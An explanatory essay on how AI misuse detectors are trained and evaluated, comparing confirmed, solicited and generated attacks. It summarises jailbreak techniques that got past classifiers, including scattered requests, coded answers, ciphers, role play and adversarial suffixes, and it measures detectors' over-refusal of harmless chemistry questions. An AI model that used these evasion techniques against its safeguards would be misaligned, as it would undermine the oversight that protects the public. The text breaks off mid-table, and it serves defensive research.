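# Real and generated attacks as training data for AI misuse detectors

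## Misuse detectors and the kinds of attack data they learn from

A misuse detector is a classifier that scores a prompt, a response or a whole conversation for harmful use of an AI model. Companies that offer large language models to the public run these detectors alongside the models to catch users who want help with fraud, weapons or breaking into computer networks. They also train the models to refuse harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes detectors for Google's Gemini models, explains that this training is not robust enough to rely on alone. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways to word a harmful request so that a model answers it anyway.

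A misuse detector learns from examples labelled harmful or harmless. Harmless examples are easy to find, but examples from people who meant harm are scarce, and companies seldom share them. Many detectors therefore learn largely from attacks written by language models or paid testers. Researchers disagree about how well these substitutes work.

### One conversation, three detectors

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they write training material for a bank's call centre and want to teach staff to recognise a phone scam. They ask for a script in which a caller poses as the bank's security team and talks a customer into reading out a login code. The chatbot writes one with warnings in the margin. In their next message, the user asks it to cut the warnings and use the names and branches from a list they provide.

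An input classifier scores the incoming prompt before the model answers. If it scores each prompt separately, it has little evidence of misuse in this case. The request for a script is suspicious but comes with a plausible explanation, and the follow-up is a request for edits.

An exchange classifier scores the response together with the prompts that led to it, and updates the score as the model writes. Once the warnings are gone and customers' names start to appear in the script, the score can rise enough to stop the response midway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains why Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, moved to this design. Attackers had got past an older pair of classifiers, one for prompts and one for responses, by scattering pieces of a request through a harmless text or by having the model answer in coded language that looked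 innocent without the question. Paid testers found less than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt in the exchange classifier as in the older pair.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes each token (a word or part of a word). Because the model computes these numbers anyway, running a probe takes almost no extra computation. In the bank example, it would give a new score at every token of the prompts and the script. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, show how such a probe performs on Beam, a model from Reflection AI. In one conversation, the user presents the destruction of billing records as a routine step in closing an account. The probe did not flag the first message, but it flagged the later request to overwrite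 the data, and then the model's own reasoning and command. A general-purpose language model that scored the same passages did not flag the request or the model's reasoning and command.

Companies often chain detectors together. In Anthropic's system, a probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger exchange classifier. A weighted average of the two scores then determines whether the system flags the exchange. In a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

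### How to measure a detector

Take an invented day with 100,000 conversations, 100 of them misuse.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All conversations | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, which in the table is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless examples that the detector flags, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is misuse, here 0.1%. This is low enough that more than nine in ten flagged conversations are harmless.

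A detector gives each example a score, and the company has to choose the threshold above which an example is flagged. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. When Alfano and colleagues set their probe to flag at most 1% of the harmless conversations in a tuning set, it caught 65.0% of the harmful passages in a separate test set. When they allowed 5%, it caught 93.1%.

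These rates depend on the examples as much as on the detector. At the 5% setting, the same probe flagged 5.4% of the harmless conversations in the test set but only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another collection. Presumably the test set contained far more hard negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble an attack, such as a security student's conversations. When choosing a threshold, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, but a false alarm on a hard negative less than half as heavily as a missed attack.

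Researchers use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random attack scores above a random harmless example; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The measure can mislead because it includes thresholds that no company would use. On a set of 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless security requests, the Beam probe had an AUROC of 0.962, against 0.953 for the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek scored higher when Alfano and colleagues counted only the thresholds with a false-positive rate below 10%.

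### Four kinds of attack data

A confirmed attack is one from deployment that an investigation has established as misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude to work out why, which leaves little doubt about the purpose of the conversations.

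An observed attack is a suspicious prompt or conversation that someone has collected from real users or public forums but not investigated. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal account of people around the world who asked ChatGPT how to make bioweapons and poisons. Experts apparently checked afterwards how accurate and helpful ChatGPT had been, but this doesn't establish what the askers wanted, because a crime novelist and a poisoner can type the same question.

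Solicited attacks come from people whom a company has paid or invited to break a system. In tests of Anthropic's classifiers, participants in a bounty programme looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all eight questions they were given about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They made about 198,000 attempts on the final version over an estimated 1,736 hours, and nobody found such a strategy.

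A generated attack is written by a language model or another program. Alfano and colleagues built a system in which one language model receives an objective and a description of a computer environment, then converses with the target model. It changes its approach when the target refuses, and it can go back to an earlier point and try something else. This system supplied 17,212 of the 52,387 conversations in their training set.

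Some attacks fit more than one category. Kramár and colleagues took attack prompts that security experts had curated and asked a Gemini model to work each one into a story. The aim of each resulting attack comes from the experts' collection, and the wording comes from the model.

### What "real" can mean

Arguments over "real" attack data tend to conflate three questions: who wrote the attack, whether its author aimed it at a deployed system, and whether anyone has established harmful intent. The answer to one often doesn't determine the answers to the others.

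Skilled people write solicited attacks, but they want a bounty, have no use for the weapon, and work on questions the company gives them. A program can also write much of an attack on real victims. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, and rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. In one data theft from a software provider's customers, agents did nearly all of the work. A rule that counts only human-written text as real would leave out a good part of these operations.

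Intent is the hardest of the three to establish. More than half of the Beam probe's training conversations (27,994) came from deployment, so their target was real. But a language model assigned every label from the text of the conversation, which is not always enough to establish intent. A fraudster and an honest but careless trainer could send the same messages and receive the same bank script, and only an investigation of the person behind the account would tell them apart.

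### Why confirmed attacks are scarce

Misuse is a small part of what people do with AI models. In its trial, Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of traffic, or one exchange in 2,000, including false alarms.

Confirming that a flagged case is an attack takes people and time. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the process starts when detection tools, staff or outside partners flag suspicious activity. Investigators review what the user was doing and how, and identify the user where the evidence allows. The company then bans the accounts and uses the findings to strengthen its defences. The review can be laborious. Anthropic's investigators tied nine accounts to a freelance team in Russia that was building software for a swarm of armed drones, and the team had used eight of the nine only for ordinary freelance jobs. In another case, a buyer for Russian defence customers sent requests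 for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, each mundane when read alone.

The published totals are correspondingly small. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states that the company had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024, or roughly two a month. One network may run many accounts and hold many conversations, so the number of usable examples is larger, but they come from few independent sources.

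Some attacks go unnoticed. The Yemeni group divided its work among many sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. A platform that resold access to virologists in countries Anthropic does not serve used a zero-data-retention arrangement to hide the content of their conversations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different AI models at different points in an operation, in which case each company has only a fragment of the evidence. The small sample of confirmed cases therefore probably overrepresents attackers whom existing methods could catch. Anthropic also observes that open malice often indicates an unsophisticated actor.

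The shortage is worse in some domains than in others. Cyber misuse supplies the most cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. It covered 13,873 separate actions and included only accounts with enough detail to study. Fraud also supplies cases. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT in apparent attempts to cheat people online. In both domains the user's purpose tends to become clear, because there is malware, stolen data or a victim.

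There is almost no such data for biological weapons. Anthropic published five biology cases in 2026 and believed it was the first private company to do so. One concerned a grant application for work at a military research institute that would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Similar work could help with vaccines. Anthropic banned the accounts but wrote of the scientists in all five cases, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It also searched 30 days of activity that it associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

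Better investigation might not help much either. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive science. If the person typing does not know what the work is for, investigators cannot learn it from the conversation. A detector for biological weapons misuse therefore has to learn from something other than confirmed attacks.

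### Where the harmless examples come from

Harmless training data can also be real or generated. Kramár and colleagues used both. They took ordinary prompts from a Google product's traffic, with personal information removed. Security experts collected hard negatives for them, such as a request to explain how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax happened. A program then assembled longer conversations that develop like a gradual attack but never turn malicious. Generating attacks can also produce harmless data, because when the target model refuses the automated attacker, the refusal is a harmless example.

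The attacks and the harmless examples in a training set need to come from the same kinds of source. If a language model wrote every attack and users wrote every harmless example, a detector could score well in training by learning to recognise machine-written prose, which would do little to help it catch a human fraudster.

There are three views on which attacks misuse detectors should learn from. Some favor training mainly on generated attacks, because developers can make them in any quantity and for any domain, including those with no confirmed cases. Others favor attacks by real people, because people who want something from a model try things that a generator's designers didn't think of. A third group would combine the two, using generated attacks for volume and breadth and the scarce real ones to correct errors that the generated ones cause.

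## The case for training on generated attacks

A company that waited for confirmed biological attacks before training a detector would have no detector when the first attack came. With generated attacks, a developer can train the detector before anyone attempts a real attack. The developer describes what someone making a dangerous request would ask for, has a language model write thousands of versions of the request, and trains the detector on them.

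Starting from a description also makes the detector easier to change. Suppose the chatbot company in the bank example allows mock scam calls for staff training, but later forbids any script that names a real bank. A developer can add the rule and generate examples that break it and examples that follow it the same day. Past investigations would offer few examples where the new rule matters, and someone would have to relabel all of them.

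Generation can also produce examples in large quantities. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an openly released prompt classifier, with a data set of 1,259,451 examples generated from written rules. About 35% are harmful, and another 48% are hard negatives, each written to fall just on the permitted side of a particular rule. It would be very hard to collect 600,000 such examples from real users, let alone match each one to a rule.

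Training on generated attacks also avoids exposing users' private information. Real conversations can contain names, medical details or trade secrets, and the people who typed them did not expect to end up in a training set. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) list privacy, coverage and adaptability as problems that generated data solved for a small detector at Apple. Generated examples also come with labels, because the developer asks for either a harmful or a harmless one, although the generator doesn't always follow the request.

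### From written rules to training examples

The best-known detectors of this kind are the pair that Anthropic later replaced with its exchange classifier. To make the training data, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) began with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language for what content is forbidden and what is permitted.

In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden list covers acquiring, making and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading the controls on buying them. The permitted list is much longer and includes ordinary chemistry, such as how fireworks get their colours, and everyday tasks, such as making a sandwich. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier is meant to catch only chemical weapons. Some permitted entries reuse words from the forbidden list,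 such as ordering a product on Amazon, scaling up agricultural production and purifying natural gas. Presumably these stop the classifier from treating words like "purify" as evidence of a weapon.

Sharma and colleagues then used a language model to write queries for every category, along with both harmful and harmless answers to each query. The model was "helpful-only", meaning it was trained to assist with any request and never trained to refuse. Even such models sometimes refuse or go off topic. A refusal labeled as a harmful answer would teach the classifier to flag refusals, so they used another language model to find and remove refusals from the data.

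The next step was augmentation, in which a program rewrites an example but keeps its meaning. It might translate a query, paraphrase it, change the operator's instructions that precede it, or recast it in the style of a known jailbreak, and it can combine several of these changes. This turns one query into many, and the classifier has to recognise the request in every wording.

Rewriting single queries doesn't produce the long conversations in which an attacker works up to a request. To generate these, Sharma and colleagues used automated red teaming, in which one language model attacks another. They gave the attacking model a forbidden question and descriptions of known jailbreak techniques. It outlined a conversation in stages and then filled in each stage.

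Contractors supplied a further pool of harmless examples. Anthropic took none of these from its users' conversations.

The generated harmless examples mattered as much as the attacks. When Sharma and colleagues left them out and kept only the contractors' pool, the classifiers' robustness to jailbreaks dropped sharply; putting them back improved it by more than 40%. This is probably because a classifier that can't tell a school chemistry lesson from a weapons question needs a high threshold to avoid flagging the lesson, which lets more attacks through. Developers can also correct such mistakes by changing the written rules. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues looked for topics that a classifier wrongly refused, added them to the permitted list and retrained the classifier, which reduced the false alarms.

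### Filtering out bad attacks

An attack generator can produce an unlimited number of bad attacks. The automated red team often got its target to give a harmful answer that no longer addressed the original question. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers on these attacks, the classifiers did worse in evaluations and refused more harmless prompts.

Sharma and colleagues dealt with this by comparing answers. A helpful-only model answered the original question directly, and a language model judged whether the answer obtained by the attack contained enough of the same information. They added only the attacks that passed to the training set. For balance, they also added about as many harmless questions on the same subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, these attacks and harmless questions made up less than 2% of the training examples.

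Sharma and colleagues left the automated red-team data out of the improved version of the classifiers because the supposedly innocent questions in it were too close to the forbidden categories and confused the classifier. The version with the best-known results was therefore trained without data from the part of the method that most resembles a live attacker.

Ilin and colleagues found the same problem at a larger scale. They trained a model with 300 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and tested it on ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real users. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall with precision, the share of flagged examples that are harmful. The model scored 0.59 with 100,000 generated examples added to its training data and 0.55 with a million, although its score on HarmBench, a collection of attacks curated by researchers, kept rising.

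To remove most of the odd examples, Ilin and colleagues kept only generated prompts that resembled a small set of real ones. They measured the resemblance with a model that represents each text as a list of numbers. The F1 score on ToxicChat rose to 0.77. This is good evidence for filtering, but the filter needed real prompts to compare against, and a developer may not have any for a harm that hasn't happened yet.

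### Tests of the first version

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype against human attackers. They invited 405 applicants through the bug-bounty company HackerOne, and about 183 took an active part over two months. The testers received a description of the system and ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get the guarded model to answer all ten. An answer counted if an automated grader rated it at least half as detailed as the answers of a model without safeguards. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report. For most of the programme, testers could try once more after learning which of their answers had passed.

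The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, so Sharma and colleagues claim only "over 3,000". None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. No report answered more than five in the full detail an unguarded model would give, and the most successful tester answered six at that standard across all their reports. Many of the partial successes came more from weaknesses in the grader than from weaknesses in the classifiers. Testers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or drew out answers so long that some of the text was bound to match the grader's checklist.

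The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is far too much for a commercial product. A detector that refuses this much will stop many attacks regardless of its training data. The bounty shows that a classifier trained on generated attacks can withstand skilled attackers, but it leaves open whether the classifier can do so at a threshold anyone would use.

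To fix this, Sharma and colleagues trained new classifiers on the chemical-weapons rules, with a longer permitted list, more data and more kinds of augmentation. This time a program composed the attacks. It combined jailbreaks from the research literature, tricks that Anthropic's testers had found, and transformations such as ciphers and translation, and applied them to ten questions about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues discarded attacks that failed even against an unguarded model, and held out 5,681 attacks built from techniques that the training augmentation had not used. Claude refused 14% of the held-out attacks without the classifiers and over 95% with them.

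The false alarm rate also became tolerable. On 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals. Anthropic reported in its February 2025 announcement that the increase was not statistically significant. Running the classifiers required 23.7% more computation.

Chemists face more false alarms than the average suggests, however. In a sample of 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the classifiers blocked a further 3.4% beyond those the model refused. They raised false alarms on 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science, compared with 1.5% of the easier chemistry questions in MMLU, another benchmark. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so Sharma and colleagues attribute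 the mistakes to the classifiers' limited grasp of chemistry and expect fewer as models improve.

The 95% may be somewhat inflated. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak data set, subject to limits on false alarms, and the held-out attacks appear to be part of that data set. The held-out techniques were also new only to the classifier that reads prompts. The classifier that reads answers did better on them, perhaps because these attacks garbled the model's answers in ways that looked suspicious.

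The scaling experiments support the argument from quantity more directly. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers on subsets of the data and found that the classifiers became substantially more robust as the subsets grew. Using more kinds of augmentation generally helped too, as did using larger classifiers. Unlike developers who rely on confirmed attacks, those who generate attacks can add data mostly by using more computing time, provided the filtering keeps up.

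### What people found, and the redesign

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats over roughly 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people had by the end of the seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The methods that worked best included ciphers, role play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones.

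Further testing of the two-classifier design revealed the scattered requests and coded answers that led to the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems in bounty programmes with eight questions each. They counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
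|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small and large exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the old design were universal jailbreaks, which took 27 hours on average to find. The exchange classifier had one, which took 100 hours.

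The training data had little to do with this improvement. Cunningham and colleagues trained both designs on data generated from written rules, and the exchange classifier needed no special training. They took the kind of classifier that used to read only prompts and gave it the answers too. The attackers seem to have got through mostly because neither of the old classifiers had access to the whole conversation. This supports using generated data, since a detector trained on it could recognise the new attacks once it had the relevant text, although it took people to find the weakness.

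The last row is Anthropic's production system. Testers found no universal jailbreak in it and one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours of work to find. According to Anthropic, the system uses roughly 1% as much compute as running the model, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

The counts are too small to rank the last three systems. At the rate in the third row, testers would have found about two vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they found one. A system can also have universal jailbreaks even if nobody finds one in a bounty programme. Participants in the third system's programme found none, but expert testers working outside it found some, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

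Cunningham and colleagues also tested their detectors on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had sought dangerous information. The best probe, set to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. This is the most direct evidence that training on generated attacks prepares a detector for attacks by people. However, the training data may also have included some attacks by people. Cunningham and colleagues limited the test to people whose exchanges had never been used to train classifiers, which suggests that some other testers' exchanges had been.

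### Small detectors for single applications

Most businesses that offer customers a chatbot can't afford large classifiers and months of paid testing, as Anthropic can. Some of them instead use small detectors, often called guardrails, trained on a few hundred or a few thousand generated examples.

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) describe in *Fence* two detectors they built at the bank JPMorgan. One protects a search engine for financial reports from prompt injection, text that tries to override an application's instructions. They had harmless queries from the application's logs but few attacks, so they trained the detector on 500 of the real queries and 500 generated attacks. Because only the attacks were generated, the detector could learn to recognize machine-written text instead of attacks.

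Their method tries to remove the stylistic giveaways from generated attacks. One language model writes an attack. A second is given the attack and a real query, guesses from the style which of the two is generated, and explains why. A third uses the explanations to rewrite the first model's instructions, and the cycle repeats until the changes stop helping.

The test set consisted entirely of real queries, of which people had labelled 467 safe and 114 unsafe. A detector that relied on the shortcut would have missed most of the unsafe ones. The trained billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 0.92 (averaged over the safe and unsafe classes), while a prompted GPT-5.2, which is much larger, reached 0.73. Training on attacks generated in a single pass, without the cycle of criticism, gave 0.86. Single-pass generation was therefore enough to beat GPT-5.2 by 0.13, and the cycle of criticism added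 a useful 0.06.

The bank's other detector, which flags questions that are off topic for a customer-service chatbot, was less successful. Its F1 was 0.66, against 0.45 for GPT-5.2, but its accuracy was only 76%, below the 77% that a detector would have scored on that test set by never flagging anything.

Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, went further and used no real labelled examples. Their system starts from a written policy and a few unlabelled samples. It lists the ways cases can vary and generates examples close to the line between allowed and forbidden. One language model then defends each example's label before a panel of others. If the panel doesn't unanimously accept the label, the system sends the example back for rewriting with the panel's objections, and discards it after too many failures.

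They tried this on four policies, including a rule that a chatbot must never reveal an employee's GPS coordinates. On human-curated test sets, a small OpenAI model trained on the generated examples was right 87% to 96% of the time, and it matched or beat every larger model they compared it with. But on three of the four policies, it scored 5 to 11 points higher on generated test examples than on human-curated ones, so a developer who tested only on generated data would have overestimated its accuracy.

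Both projects support the claim that a developer can build a working detector for a new policy without collecting incidents. They are weaker evidence about misuse, because most of these policies concern how a business chatbot should behave, and a customer who strays off topic isn't trying to hide anything.

### Whether testers can stand in for attackers

None of these evaluations used confirmed attacks. In the test that produced the 95% figure, a program assembled the attacks from techniques that researchers had already listed. It could combine these techniques in ways nobody had tried but couldn't add new ones. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic benchmarks risks fitting detectors to a narrow set of test cases, and they consider regular testing by people essential.

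The people in the bounty programmes were inventive, but their task differed from a real attacker's. They worked on questions that Anthropic had chosen, and they could earn money for an answer with half the detail of an unguarded model's. Somebody building a weapon needs all the detail, but may need help with only one or two steps, and a bounty that rewards universal jailbreaks is a poor test of how easily they could get that help.

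Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because they are mainly worried about people without expertise, who would need help at every step. Their example is a project with 50 steps that must all succeed. If an unguarded model gives a novice a 95% chance at each step, the chance of finishing is 0.95 to the 50th power, or about 8%. For the guarded model, they use their best tester's results and assume that the novice gets detailed answers at 60% of the steps and partial answers at the rest. Detailed answers still give a 95% chance of success, while partial ones give 50%. The average chance per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the chance of finishing falls to about two in a million.

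They offer this as an illustration, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. A real novice who fails at a step can go back and ask again. The model also doesn't apply to a trained chemist who is stuck at a single point.

Defenders of generated attacks can reply that nobody has a better test for these weapons, because there is no collection of confirmed attacks to try a detector on. Testers also have advantages that real attackers lack. Anthropic told them how the system worked and whether their answers had passed, while a real attacker has to find out whether an answer works by following its instructions, which is slow and dangerous. The method also worked in this case, since paid testers exposed the weaknesses of the two-classifier design and Anthropic replaced it.

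This reply is convincing for weapons of mass destruction, but it doesn't apply to fraud or hacking, where companies have investigated and banned hundreds of accounts and could test their detectors on what those users did. It also justifies red teaming only as a way to test, which doesn't imply that the training data should be generated too. Cunningham and colleagues themselves suggest that training data closer to production traffic could improve classifiers.

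## The case for training on attacks by real people

It took people to find the weakness in Anthropic's first pair of classifiers, as supporters of real attack data would expect. A person keeps trying until something works, whereas a generator writes the kinds of attack its designers describe.

Real attackers also choose their own aims, which can be hard to guess. A language model asked to imagine a phone-fraud gang will probably write requests for scam scripts, but a gang that is already calling a bank's customers may want to know why so many hang up at the second question. The rocket builders in Yemen asked Claude about a failed test flight, and the buyer for Russian defence customers asked for price quotes. Someone drawing up a list of forbidden requests could easily leave out both requests.

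People also adapt to the system they are attacking. When a company blocks one wording, those who relied on it look for another, so recent attacks on a deployed model show where it is weak now. Programs can adapt as well, but the automated attacker that Alfano and colleagues built only works towards objectives that someone gives it.

Generated attacks can also be recognizable by their wording. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, generated prompts tend to have uniform grammar and overly explicit requests. Its developers had their generator copy the length, tone and vocabulary of prompts from real users and benchmarks, so even a detector with over a million generated examples relies on text written by people. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) documents two other signs, unusual length and a lack of variety, in harmful text that a model produces when researchers alter its internal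 activations.

In *Mozilla protected your data; now we protect your LLM*, McBride dismisses synthetic data as "educated guesses about what an attack might look like". McBride's employer sells a detector trained partly on attacks from a bug bounty. Companies can also look for attacks in their own traffic, as OpenAI was doing by 2022.

### Searching production traffic for rare cases

OpenAI's moderation tool flags sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Some of these are very rare. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled and hateful threats in 0.017%. At that rate, a person labelling random prompts would have to read almost six million to find 1,000 hateful threats.

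OpenAI used active learning, in which the current detector helps to choose the examples that people label next. The detector first scored a large random batch of production data, with personal information masked. Three methods then selected examples in parallel. One picked examples at random, to keep some of the training data representative of ordinary traffic. Another picked examples that scored above a threshold in some category and so were likely to be harmful. The third picked examples with scores near 0.5, where the detector was least certain. After people labelled the selected examples, OpenAI retrained the detector and repeated the cycle.

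To test this, Markov and colleagues trained a detector on 6,000 labelled public examples and then ran three rounds of selection, once with active learning and once with random selection. In each round they drew about 2,000 production examples from a pool of 500,000. About 40% of the examples chosen by active learning contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. In individual categories, active learning found 10 to 22 times as many harmful examples. For hateful threats, it found about 13 in a batch of 2,000, while random selection found fewer than one. Detection also improved more with active learning than with random selection in every category.

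Another experiment compared sources of training data by how well the resulting detectors performed on production traffic. Performance was measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. Training on about 90,000 public examples gave an average of 0.38 across eight categories. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the average to 0.46, and then adding 60,000 labelled production examples raised it to 0.71. The change was largest for self-harm, where the score rose from 0.06 to 0.09 and then to 0.62.

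This is strong evidence that a detector for production traffic should be trained on production traffic, but weaker evidence against generated data, because the synthetic examples had a narrower purpose. Markov and colleagues built them largely from templates to stop the detector from treating any mention of a demographic group as hateful. These examples raised the score on hateful content from 0.42 to 0.55, and OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* still cites that gain for a later model. A large batch of unchecked text from GPT-3 made the detector worse, but GPT-3 was a far weaker generator than today's models.

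Active learning is also likely to miss attacks worded so that the detector scores them near zero, which matters more for misuse than for moderation. Two of its three selection methods rely on the detector's own score, so only the random sample can pick up these attacks, and that sample contains very few attacks of any kind. Active learning is therefore good at finding more of the attacks that the detector already partly recognises. To find the rest, a company needs another lead, such as a victim's report or an investigation of the account.

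### Real data from the wrong setting

Reading real traffic can reveal kinds of attack that nobody was looking for. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected prompts that users had typed into a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna over two weeks in spring 2023. While labelling the prompts as toxic or harmless, they noticed that some users hid toxic requests inside innocent-looking text to trick the chatbot. They added a separate label for these jailbreaks. Of the 10,166 prompts in the final collection, about 7% were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreaks.

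Lin and colleagues then trained the same small language model on each of six older toxicity datasets, on all six combined, and on half of ToxicChat, and tested every version on the other half of ToxicChat. The best of the older datasets gave an F1 of 0.52, the combination gave 0.43, and ToxicChat gave 0.72. The model trained on the combination caught 5% of jailbreaks, while the one trained on ToxicChat caught 84%.

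However, people had written much of the older data. It came mainly from social media, where users state their views, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions. The result therefore supports training on data from the setting where the detector will work, rather than on human-written data in general. The model trained on ToxiGen, an older machine-generated dataset, caught 80% of the jailbreaks, but it did so by flagging far too many prompts, only 20% of which were toxic.

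OpenAI's moderation tool caught 12% of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat, even though OpenAI had trained its moderation models on real traffic. This may be partly because OpenAI defined its categories differently. The tool's threshold also seems to have been high, since 84% of what it flagged was toxic. Still, training on real data from one company's users evidently didn't make the tool good at detecting toxic prompts from another chatbot's users.

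Later experiments show the same dependence on the setting. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a detector on 86,759 items. Most were generated, and only 1,888 were prompts from real chatbot users. When they left those prompts out, the F1 score on ToxicChat fell by 10.3 points. Scores on the other four public tests of prompt classification fell by about one point in total, and the score on WildGuard's own test of generated prompts fell from 88.9 to 88.7. A developer using only that last test would have seen almost no benefit from the real prompts.

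In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a detector for finance, medicine and law. Removing 8,859 prompts from real users lowered its average F1 on public tests from 85.7 to 84.1, and removing 27,887 examples from human-written safety datasets lowered it to 81.3. Neither change made any real difference on ExpGuard's own test of generated specialist prompts. Removing the generated specialist data lowered the score on that test from 93.3 to 85.3 but barely changed the public average. Each kind of data helped mainly on tests that resembled it, so the case for real attacks depends on how closely they resemble the attacks a detector will face.

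Companies have since replaced the detectors of 2022 and 2023. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), its newer tool builds on GPT-4o and handles images as well as text. OpenAI has also released gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a written policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the model therefore doesn't have to infer the rules from a large number of labelled examples. It reaches an F1 of about 0.80 on ToxicChat, above the 0.72 of the small model that Lin and colleagues trained on ToxicChat itself, though the two scores may have been calculated differently. Labelled data still has some value, since classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, according to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss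 safeguard*.

### What bug-bounty attacks added to SusFactor

The largest reported benefit of real attack data comes from 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. 0DIN offers $500 to $15,000 for a way to break a widely used AI model. The attack must be original, previously unreported and effective against the latest generation of models. 0DIN adds the attacks to a collection called the Threat Feed.

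In *SusFactor*, Silverstein, Golub and colleagues used the feed to train a prompt classifier with 560 million parameters, small enough to run without specialised chips. Of its 68,935 training examples, 3,426 were attacks from the feed. Most of the other attacks, 15,000 of them, were generated attacks from the public dataset WildJailbreak. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced the method used to generate them, in which a language model extracts jailbreak tactics from real conversations and combines several to disguise a plain harmful request. The harmless examples were 25,000 hard negatives from WildJailbreak and almost as many ordinary prompts from WildChat.

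Silverstein and colleagues then retrained the same classifier without the feed. They tested both versions on 338 successful attacks from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and on 100 harmless prompts. Without the feed, the classifier missed 77.5% of the attacks, up from 12.1%, and its AUROC fell from 0.954 to 0.733. The feed had supplied only 5% of the training examples but 18% of the attacks, and the training procedure sampled them about twice as often as it otherwise would have.

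Three methods produced the test attacks. GCG and DSN add a suffix of seemingly random characters to an openly harmful request and automatically adjust the suffix until the target model complies. PAIR uses a language model to rewrite the request as fluent prose with an innocent pretext. The published percentages imply the following counts.

| Method | Attacks | Missed with the feed | Missed without the feed |
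|---|---|---|---|
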